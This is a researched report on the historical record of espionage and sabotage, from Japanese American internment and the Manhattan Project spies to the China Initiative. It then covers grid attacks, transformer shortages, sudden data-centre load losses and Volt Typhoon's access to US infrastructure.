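Hawaii was closer to Japan than the West Coast was and had already been attacked. It had nearly 158,000 residents of Japanese ancestry, more than the army removed from the West Coast. They made up over 35% of the islands' population, compared with little more than 1% on the West Coast. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians' *Hawaii* reports that the authorities took fewer than 2,000 of them, or about 1%, into custody during the war.

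A week after Pearl Harbor, Navy Secretary Frank Knox claimed that a fifth column, meaning hidden supporters of the enemy, had helped the attackers. Investigators found no sabotage in Hawaii before, during or after the attack. Fear of sabotage had made the bombing worse, because the army's commander there had ordered aircraft parked close together so that guards could protect them, which made them easy targets from the air.

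Some people of Japanese ancestry in Hawaii did help Japan. Japan's consulate in Honolulu ran a spy who watched the fleet, and a local clerk drove him around. On the small island of Niihau, an American-born man helped a crashed Japanese pilot take hostages. Neither case involved sabotage of infrastructure, and the spying was a reason to put the consulate under surveillance.

Hawaii had a large population of Japanese ancestry but did not have the extensive sabotage that would be expected if ancestry were a good guide to it. This is strong evidence that the army could have protected the West Coast without removing everyone of Japanese ancestry. Hawaii was under martial law until October 1944, however, so its record does not show that the coast would have been safe with no precautions. The army imposed curfews and censorship, replaced civilian courts with military ones and detained the people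 it most suspected. These measures restricted the freedom of everyone on the islands and may have deterred some sabotage.

Hawaii's restraint came from practical need as well as tolerance. General Delos Emmons, who took command after Pearl Harbor, resisted pressure from Washington for mass removal partly because he needed the workers. People of Japanese ancestry made up most of the islands' carpenters and much of their other skilled labour. Ships to carry them to the mainland were also scarce. On the West Coast, by contrast, some white farmers who competed with Japanese Americans had campaigned for their removal.

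### Korematsu and redress

Fred Korematsu, a California-born welder, was convicted of refusing to leave his home area and challenged the conviction. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three, deferring to the army's judgement that the danger had been real. Humanities writes that the War Department had invented hundreds of subversive incidents to support its case. The FBI and the federal radio regulator had already contradicted DeWitt's claims about illegal radio signals to Japanese ships, but government lawyers did not tell the court. One of the dissenters was Owen Roberts, who had held Germany liable for Black Tom five years earlier.

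A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because the government had withheld evidence. The Supreme Court's majority repudiated the 1944 decision in 2018.

In 1980, Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians to review the removal. After 20 days of hearings, the commission concluded in *Personal Justice Denied*, published in December 1982, that fear of sabotage and espionage had driven the policy. It found no documented act of either by a Japanese American or Japanese resident on the West Coast. It rejected the claim of military necessity and blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

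The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 apologised for the removal and granted $20,000 to each person still alive when President Ronald Reagan signed it. The government eventually paid about 82,000 people a total of $1.6 billion.

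## Atomic spies, Qian Xuesen and the China Initiative

In Hawaii the army left most people of Japanese ancestry free partly because it could not replace their labour. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had the same difficulty with physicists. Many of the best were refugees from Germany, Italy and Hungary, and the project needed their help long before anyone could be sure of their loyalty.

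### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union was fighting on the American side, but it also had agents in the project. They committed espionage, not sabotage, and nobody has shown that they delayed the American bomb. These are the four best known:

| Spy | Native of | Work | What he passed on | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Germany | Theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb | 14-year sentence, of which he served nine |
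| Theodore Hall | New York | Physicist at Los Alamos | The principle behind the same bomb | None |
| David Greenglass | New York | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Rough sketches of bomb parts | 15-year sentence, of which he served nine and a half |
| George Koval | Iowa | Army radiation-safety technician at plants in Tennessee and Ohio | Information about the plants and the materials they made | None |

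Fuchs was the only one from abroad. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, also a native of New York.

The United States never properly vetted Fuchs. He was a communist who had fled the Nazis. Britain interned him as a German in 1940, released him within months and made him a citizen in 1942. MI5, the British security service, had a report from a German consulate that he was a communist, but the Nazis called many of their opponents communists. Fuchs began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. When he joined the British team on the project in late 1943, the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable.

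The American-born spies had less trouble passing security checks. Hall was 18 when the project recruited him from Harvard, so he had little past to check. Greenglass had belonged to a communist youth group and left it out when he applied for clearance. Koval had moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932, earned a degree in Moscow and returned in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The army drafted him, gave him technical training and posted him to the project without discovering any of this.

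The main evidence came years later from Soviet wartime cables, which American codebreakers began to read in 1946. The cables led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His confession led the FBI to his courier and then to Greenglass, whose testimony helped convict his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius. The government executed them in 1953. Other cables pointed to Hall, but the government never charged him, because he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him and using the cables in court would have revealed the codebreaking.

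### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies that it saved them two to three years. They tested a lighter and more powerful design in 1951, but by then they had learned from the American one.

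Two facts favor the lower estimates. The Soviet project was short of uranium in its early years, and a bomb design was no use until reactors had made enough plutonium. Lavrenty Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the project, also distrusted the intelligence and often used it to check his scientists' results instead of sparing them the work.

### What the émigrés contributed

Refugees had helped start the project that Fuchs betrayed. In March 1940 Otto Frisch, from Austria, and Rudolf Peierls, from Germany, were working in Birmingham when they calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. The true figure is higher, but most physicists had assumed a bomb would need tons. Britain had kept them away from its secret radar research because of their origins, which left them free to think about uranium. Their memorandum led to a British study that helped persuade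 the United States to attempt a bomb.

American officials were suspicious too. A 1940 army intelligence report advised against employing Enrico Fermi, an Italian, or Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, on secret work. Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and in December 1942 Fermi's team produced the first one. Hans Bethe, from Germany, led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos.

A ban on foreign nationals would have kept out Fuchs, but also Frisch, Peierls and Fermi, who did not become an American citizen until 1944. It would not have kept out Hall, Greenglass, Koval or Seborer. Without the émigrés, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945. Excluding them might have delayed the American project by as much time as all the spies saved the Soviet project.

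Political history was a better guide than birthplace, since all of these spies were communists or communist sympathisers. But many communists and sympathisers did not spy. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had communist friends, and his brother Frank, another physicist on the project, had been a party member. There is no good evidence that either was a spy. Checking for communist ties could have led to closer questions about Fuchs and Greenglass, but it could not settle whether a person was disloyal.

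### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, whose name Americans spelled Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States from China in 1935 to study aeronautics. He became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and co-founded its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During World War II the army cleared him for secret work, although he was a foreign national. In 1945 it sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

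In June 1950, five months after Fuchs confessed, FBI agents asked Qian whether he had been a communist, and the army withdrew his clearance. In the late 1930s he had attended gatherings at a Caltech colleague's house, where some guests were Communist Party members. Investigators also had a 1938 party document that listed him as a member. Qian denied joining and said the gatherings were social. Whether he ever joined is still unresolved, but no evidence has emerged that he spied.

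Qian could not do much of his work without clearance, and he decided to go to China. Customs officers seized his books and papers before they could be shipped, and officials told the press that some of the material was secret. Some tables of logarithms were mistaken for codes. Immigration officers arrested him in September and held him for two weeks.

Immigration officials then ruled that Qian must be deported as a former communist, while other officials forbade him to leave because he knew too much about rockets. For five years he had to stay in the Los Angeles area, where he taught and did unclassified research. The delay made his knowledge of particular American weapons less useful to China, but he kept his general expertise. The United States let him leave in September 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China.

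In 1956 Qian became the first director of the Chinese defence ministry's missile research academy. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. China had other capable scientists, and its first missile copied one the Soviet Union had supplied, so it would probably have developed missiles without him. There is no good estimate of how many years he saved.

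Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the country, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Some Chinese accounts hold that Qian had always meant to go home, but his application for citizenship suggests otherwise. If he would have stayed, the United States gave China its most senior rocket scientist because of a suspicion it never proved.

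### The aims of the China Initiative

The US Justice Department began a systematic effort against Chinese espionage in November 2018. Attorney General Sessions (2018) said in *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* that the department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016, but had charged three people since the start of 2017. It was also prosecuting five cases of trade-secret theft for the Chinese government's benefit. The rise in charges does not show that spying had increased, because the number of charges also depends on how hard prosecutors look.

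Sessions also announced a serious new case. Prosecutors accused a Chinese state-owned company, the Taiwanese company UMC and three individuals of stealing memory-chip secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from the American chipmaker Micron. One of the accused was an insider who had been president of a company that Micron bought. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A judge acquitted the Chinese company in 2024.

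The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) listed ten goals. Several dealt with companies, such as reviewing foreign investments and protecting telecommunications supply chains. Another was a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China had drawn into transferring technology. Prosecutors pursued academics under this goal, which led to most of the controversy.

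### What the prosecutions found

The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao compiled their own database for *MIT Technology Review* in 2021. They found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that an academic had failed to disclose ties to China on a form.

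About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. This understates the prosecutors' success, because many of the others were awaiting trial or were in China, where the United States could not arrest them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academics were openly investigated and two dozen were prosecuted.

The large share of defendants with Chinese heritage does not prove bias, because a programme about China was always likely to investigate people with connections there. The way many of the academic cases ended is more damaging:

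- Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021 for allegedly hiding Chinese ties from a funding agency. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. According to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*, they conceded that they could no longer prove their case. Chen said that his family had gone through "a living hell" for 371 days, as Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reported. His laboratory had closed and his research group had broken up.
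- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, faced charges of hiding Chinese ties from NASA. A first jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, writes that prosecutors could not show he had misled the agency.
- Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, came under suspicion after a dispute over credit for a paper. The South China Morning Post reports that a co-author demanded $310,000 and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022, but a judge threw out three and an appeal court overturned the last in 2024.

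Some of the other prosecutions succeeded. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology from companies including GE Aviation. He had tried to recruit a GE engineer with access to the technology. Another jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who has no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his participation in a Chinese recruitment programme. That verdict did not establish that China had obtained any secrets.

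The American Conservative's *The China Initiative Wasn't Racist* calls the programme fairly successful. *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial by the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals (Thorp, 2022), found very little evidence that the programme had uncovered real transfers of trade secrets. Thorp is closer to the truth about universities, but the Micron and GE cases show that his conclusion is too broad for industry. The initiative would have been easier to defend if it had been limited to cases of actual or attempted theft.

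### Why the department ended it

The department dropped the programme in February 2022 after a three-month review. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, its head of national security, Olsen (2022), said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions, and he still thought China posed a greater threat than any other country. But he concluded that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also feared that the grant cases were deterring scientists from working in the United States, and that distrust would discourage the communities China targets from helping the authorities.

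Olsen replaced the initiative with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. His division would supervise academic cases more closely and consider whether a researcher who left something out of a disclosure had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether it affected national security. Researchers who corrected their own disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution. These rules addressed the weakness of the Chen and Hu cases more directly than the new name did. Prosecutors continued to bring cases over alleged theft for China, including the later one against the Google engineer Linwei Ding.

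### Fear and departures among scientists

A 2023 PNAS study by Xie and colleagues is one of the most detailed attempts to measure the China Initiative's effect on scientists of Chinese descent. The United States could lose many scientists, because Chinese students earned about 17% of its science and engineering doctorates in 2020, and about 87% of Chinese graduates had stayed to work.

The researchers first used the institutional addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved from the United States back to China. By 2018, the number returning each year was four to five times the 2005–2010 average for junior scientists and three to four times the average for experienced ones. By 2021, it had reached five to six times the 2005–2010 average in most fields, though the return of junior life scientists slowed.

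The steep rise before 2018 shows that something other than the initiative was drawing scientists back. China was offering generous funding, good salaries and prestige. The researchers say the trend sped up after 2018. This fits their view that the initiative pushed people out, but better offers from China or growing hostility towards Asians during the pandemic could also explain it. Samson writes that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021 and that the initiative accelerated them, though most of that period came before the initiative began.

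For the second part, the researchers surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The main results were:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research.
- 65% were worried about collaborating with China.
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45% of those who had received federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Most people who planned to avoid grants feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms.
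- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The respondents were not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that people affected by the initiative may have been more likely to reply and to stress its harm. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and prosecutors dropped his case during the survey. Two similar surveys gave consistent results, though they could share the same bias.

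The initiative is also hard to separate from other causes of fear. As reasons for feeling unsafe, 67% of respondents cited government investigations and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Few of those who had thought about leaving had gone, and Xie and colleagues say that the number returning to China was very small compared with the number who stayed.

A small number of departures can still matter if the people are exceptional. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent computer scientist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, and went to head an AI institute at Peking University. Chinese social media users sarcastically thanked President Donald Trump for sending him back.

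Related investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, provide stronger evidence of lost work. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* finds that after these investigations, scholars who had collaborated with China published less in the life sciences and their papers had less impact. This is a measure of what scientists produced rather than how they said they felt. The researchers also interviewed 12 scientists, about half of Chinese heritage. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years.

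### Attempts to revive the programme

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the initiative's policies. Representative Tom Cole defended them as a response to Chinese technology theft. Lawmakers removed the instructions in January 2026, after 82 groups backed a letter of protest, according to Samson.

Some lawyers think the policy returned anyway. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reported similar claims from immigration lawyers and activists. Fisher said most investigations had not led to charges, and another lawyer said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement because it attracts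 less attention. Both claims are hard to check, because investigations without charges leave little public record.

Most of the public criminal cases concern biological samples and junior researchers on temporary visas. 聯合新聞網's *美重啟中國計畫*, a Taiwanese summary of reports in *Science* and the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, says the United States had convicted and deported four Chinese postdoctoral researchers by May 2026. One case involved a wheat fungus that prosecutors described as a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism. Several plant scientists replied that the strain was already widespread in the United States. Another researcher, Youhuang Xiang of Indiana University, pleaded guilty in April after spending four months in custody over undeclared *E. coli* samples. Officials say strict enforcement protects American farming. Smuggling biological material is a crime regardless of nationality,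 but a conviction for it does not show that the person was working for China.

Roger Innes, an American biologist at Indiana University who had employed Xiang, gave expert evidence that the fungus was ordinary research material and called the prosecutions political. In early May, unidentified officers sealed his laboratory, disrupting the work of 40 to 50 people nearby, and some experimental plants died. The university at first said the Department of Agriculture had asked for the closure, but the department denied it.

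## Attacks on electricity grids

People who attack electricity grids have mostly done so without inside access, because much of the equipment stands outdoors in fenced yards and hackers can reach some control systems from abroad. In five prominent attacks since 2013, two by gunfire and three by hacking, the longest outage lasted about four days.

### Metcalf and Moore County

A substation is a yard of transformers and switches that changes the voltage of electricity on its way to users. In the early hours of 16 April 2013, one or more gunmen fired on Metcalf, a transmission substation near San Jose, California. They damaged 17 transformers, at a cost of about $15 million. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and asked customers to use less, and there was no major outage. Repairs took 27 days.

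Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) at the time, later described the attack as the most significant act of domestic terrorism against the American grid. The FBI said it did not think a terrorist organisation was responsible. In October 2015 Caitlin Durkovich, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told an energy conference that there was "some indication it was an insider". She did not set out her evidence, but two publicly known facts fit her suspicion. The attackers seemed familiar with the site, and someone had cut communications cables nearby shortly before the shooting. An employee or contractor could have known where the cables ran, but so could an outsider who had studied the site. Nobody was charged, and insider involvement remains a serious but unproven official suspicion.

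On the evening of 3 December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 45,000 customers lost power, for up to four days. The county closed its schools and imposed a night curfew. An 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine died, and the state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Rumours linked the shooting to protests against a drag show in the county that evening, but the police announced no evidence of a connection. Two years later, they had arrested nobody.

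No investigator has publicly tied either attack to a state. Because nobody knows the motives, the attacks may not count as sabotage in the sense used here, but they still help show how physical damage affects a grid. Metcalf suffered far more damage than the Moore County substations, yet its customers lost almost no power because it belonged to a network with several routes for power. The Moore County substations served a largely rural area with few other routes.

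### Cyberattacks in Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015 hackers caused the first publicly known blackout by cyberattack. They had spent months inside the computer networks of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies before they disconnected about 30 substations. Roughly 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours, until crews restored supply by operating the switches by hand. The hackers had also disabled computers and control equipment, and some of the grid was still running without its normal automation months later.

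A second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit one transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity supply for roughly an hour. The software was more advanced than in 2015, since it could operate grid equipment automatically, but the outage was shorter. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the hackers had also meant to cause lasting physical damage but had made mistakes. If he is right, the attack was more dangerous than the short outage suggests.

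In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of operations that included both Ukrainian attacks. The officers have not stood trial. Security companies had independently traced the attacks to the same group, which they call Sandworm, so the indictment is not the only basis for the attribution.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 had more targets but less effect. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, lists more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant supplying heat to almost half a million customers. The attack came during a period of low temperatures and snowstorms. CERT Polska judged its aim to be purely destructive and compared it to arson. According to Paganini's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat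 Facilities in Poland* (2026), the hackers disrupted communications with the sites but did not interrupt electricity generation or heat.

In August, after more than three months of further investigation, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that hackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant that December, using a route investigators had not seen before. A count of victims made a month after an attack can therefore be too low.

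Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska attributed the attack to a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) lists Berserk Bear and Dragonfly among the group's other names. The security company ESET instead named Sandworm, with medium confidence, and Dragos did too, according to the encyclopedia entry *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*. All three blamed a Russian state service, so the case against Russia is stronger than the case against any one agency.

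| Attack | Customers who lost power | Time without power | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 (gunfire) | No major outage | None of note | 27 days |
| Moore County, 2022 (gunfire) | About 45,000 | Up to four days | Service back in four days |
| Ukraine, 2015 (hacking) | About 225,000 | One to six hours | Control systems impaired for months |
| Kyiv, 2016 (hacking) | About a fifth of the city's supply | About an hour | Service back in about an hour |
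| Poland, 2025 (hacking) | None | None | Communications with the sites had to be restored |

Hackers cut off power to the most people, but in Ukraine they left the heavy machinery intact, so crews could switch the power back on. Crews can do this only if the company still has switches that work by hand and enough staff who know how to use them. Hackers also need time to prepare, and before the 2015 blackout they had hidden access for months. This is known as pre-positioning, and Chinese hackers have since done it at American utilities.

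### Why transformers are slow to replace

Most outages end in hours because automatic switches disconnect lines and transformers before a fault can ruin them. Operators then find the fault and reconnect everything else. In August 2003 an accidental blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most had it back within two days, since little equipment had broken. Utilities have standard spares for poles and wires that storms bring down.

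Utilities usually order each large power transformer for a particular substation, with voltages, dimensions and connections to match, so a spare from elsewhere may not fit. Few factories can build these transformers, and only one American company makes the special steel for their cores. The heaviest weigh several hundred tons and travel on special railcars or trailers.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that imports met about 80% of American demand for power transformers and that the average wait was 128 weeks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's estimate of more than four years is more plausible for the largest units. New data centres are lengthening the wait, because they and the power stations that supply them also need transformers. South Korea is a major supplier, so a war in the Pacific could delay deliveries when American utilities needed them most.

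Utilities keep some spare transformers and have agreed to share them after an attack. In a 2012 trial backed by the Department of Homeland Security, engineers moved three adaptable emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. So a transformer can be replaced quickly if a suitable spare already exists. In 2017 the Energy Department recommended relying on the industry's own pools of spares instead of building a federal reserve. Those pools could replace a few lost transformers but probably not dozens at once.

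Damaged transformers can sometimes be repaired. Pacific Gas and Electric repaired the 17 damaged transformers at Metcalf in 27 days, whereas new ones would have taken years to arrive.

### The federal study and the rules after Metcalf

In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an unpublished FERC study of the US grid. FERC's analysts had modelled the loss of a small number of important substations on a hot day, when demand is high, and concluded that this could black out most of the country. According to an internal memo, power might be out for 18 months or more if attackers also damaged the supply of replacement transformers.

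Some in the industry disputed the conclusion. Operators can cut off some customers or split a failing grid into sections to save part of it, so a model that gives them little chance to respond will make failure look more likely. FERC's acting head, Cheryl LaFleur, objected to the publication because she thought it could help attackers. Because the study remained secret, outsiders could not check its assumptions.

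Much more would also have to go wrong for a blackout to last 18 months than for it to start. The closest real test is Russia's open missile and drone campaign against Ukraine's grid, which began in October 2022. It destroyed many large transformers and led to months of rationing, but Ukraine could export electricity again by April 2023. Later strikes, many of them on power stations, brought the shortages back. Ukraine had spares and received equipment from other European countries, so a country without such help might have recovered more slowly. Still, heavy transformer losses seem more likely to cause months of rationing than an 18-month blackout.

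In March 2014 FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, to draft a physical-security rule. FERC approved the rule that November. It requires transmission owners to identify the substations whose loss could set off a wider collapse, have another organisation check the list, and plan protection for those sites. Pacific Gas and Electric announced about $100 million of security spending over three years, but in August 2014 burglars still broke into the Metcalf substation and stole construction equipment.

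FERC ordered a review of the rule less than two weeks after the Moore County shooting. NERC found that companies assessed their substations inconsistently, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. RTO Insider's *CIP-014* reports that panelists at a conference held by FERC and NERC opposed mandatory minimum protection for critical facilities. Customers would pay the high cost of adding fences and cameras at thousands of substations.

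NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025) was the third draft of the revised standard. NERC's board did not adopt the final version until June 2026, and NERC filed it for approval that July, more than three and a half years after the shooting. The standard would probably still not cover substations like those in Moore County, because their loss harms one area without endangering the wider grid.

### The Virginia disturbance of July 2024

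At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a device that protects equipment from lightning failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Nobody had attacked it. Automatic controls tried three times from each end to put the line back into service, which often works when a fault is brief. This fault was permanent, so the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Each time, local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

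NERC's *Incident Review* reports that about 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid almost at once. The data centres' own equipment, not the utility, disconnected them by switching to backup power in response to the voltage dips. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of sites at 60.

Some backup systems return to the grid automatically as soon as the voltage recovers. Others count voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, stay on backup until a person switches them back. A third type, which runs on energy stored in a flywheel while a diesel engine starts, usually has to be switched back manually too. About 1,260 MW of demand stayed off the grid for hours, mostly because repeated attempts to restore the line caused enough dips to keep the second type on backup.

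Generation has to match demand from second to second. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they had no plan for losing this much demand. The excess supply raised the grid's frequency from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and it took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to bring it down. A larger rise could damage equipment or make power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which might cause a blackout. NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level, so the claim that Virginia "narrowly avoided power cuts" goes too far.

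Another group of data centres disconnected from the grid in February 2025. The regional grid operator, PJM, puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, gave 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. Losing that much demand is comparable in size to losing a large nuclear plant, except that it raises the grid's frequency instead of lowering it.

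The next event was more than twice as large. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure took a line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW began moving to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to leave the grid. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* gives the total as about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest load transfer PJM has experienced.

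PJM lost nearly 4% of its demand and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes that the standards allow. However, the company expects the large computing sites it serves to grow from about 10,000 MW to as much as 40,000 MW by 2030. The line failed in an ordinary way and the protective equipment worked properly. A saboteur who damaged a line could in principle set off the same reaction, with an effect on the grid out of proportion to the damage.

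### What regulators have done since

Until 2026, data centres were largely outside the federal reliability rules. According to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, regulators had treated them mainly as ordinary customers, whereas power stations and transmission owners have had to follow mandatory standards since Congress changed the law in 2005.

NERC began by warning the companies it already regulated. Their responses to an alert in September 2025 persuaded its board that the risk needed immediate action, and in April 2026 the board approved a stronger alert telling grid companies to improve how they model, study and monitor computing loads. The resolution, in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), refers to numerous sudden losses of computing load since 2022, in both Texas and the eastern grid, that planning studies had not predicted.

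NERC was also drafting standards for the data centres themselves, on a voluntary timetable. Six days before the July event, FERC made the timetable compulsory in its order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which required NERC to file the first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The first set passed its final industry ballot in October. It would cover computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026).

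The first standards do not require computing sites to stay connected through a brief disturbance, an ability engineers call ride-through. The lack of such a requirement is the main problem in Virginia. NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027, but PJM has proposed its own rules without waiting for them. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that the two organisations sent FERC separate proposals in November. PJM's rules would apply from January 2027 to computing sites of 50 MW or more, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

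Data-centre owners have reason to disconnect early because a voltage dip can interrupt expensive computers and their cooling. PJM considers the centres' settings too sensitive for routine faults. It addressed a similar problem with wind and solar farms through voluntary guidelines in 2019. PJM says its new rules would have reduced the effects of the July event, though this assumes the sites had followed them.

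Other rules could decide which users lose power in a shortage. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes changes that six regional grid operators proposed after FERC questioned their treatment of large customers in June 2026. The proposals differ, but they include arrangements for users who can reduce their demand on request. In a wartime shortage, operators might therefore ask AI sites to cut back before households, which would protect the grid but reduce the computing available.

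### What backup power covers

The data centres that disconnected from the grid in Virginia were designed to keep computing without it. Batteries or flywheels immediately take over and power the computers through a brief disturbance or until diesel generators start. Batteries typically last only minutes. The generators can run both the computers and the cooling, usually for one or two days on fuel stored at the site. Owners arrange fuel deliveries for longer outages.

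That would have been enough for either of the Ukrainian blackouts. A site in an outage like Moore County's would have needed more fuel. Supplying it is much harder for a large AI campus than for an ordinary data centre. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a site drawing 1,000 MW would use about 1.7 million gallons a day, or nearly 190 tanker loads. In a regional blackout, hospitals and waterworks would need the same fuel and drivers.

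Backup power varies between AI sites. Training can stop and resume from a saved copy of the model, so some developers do without generators for some of their training equipment. They would lose hours of work in a short blackout. Services that answer users' requests need continuous power or another site to take over. A few campuses generate their own electricity from natural gas, which makes them less dependent on the grid but reliant on a pipeline.

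Generators are not a practical substitute for a transformer that takes years to replace. A missile or drone strike can wreck a data centre, but losing power does not destroy the chips inside. The owner could move them to another building, if it could find one with enough spare power and cooling. A long outage would therefore leave part of the compute stock idle until the owner restored the site's supply or moved the chips.

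## Volt Typhoon: Chinese access to US infrastructure networks

American agencies say a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon has had hidden access to US infrastructure for years, compared with months for the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout. The group has caused no publicly known blackout or loss of water, so the dispute is over what the access is for and how much harm the group could do with it.

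### What the agencies found

The fullest official account is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory that CISA, the NSA and the FBI published in February 2024. CISA helps to protect American civilian networks, and the NSA is the country's electronic intelligence agency. Agencies from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the warning.

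The American agencies, which had helped victims investigate break-ins, confirmed that Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The victims were on the US mainland and in US territories, including Guam, a Pacific island with major American air and naval bases. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

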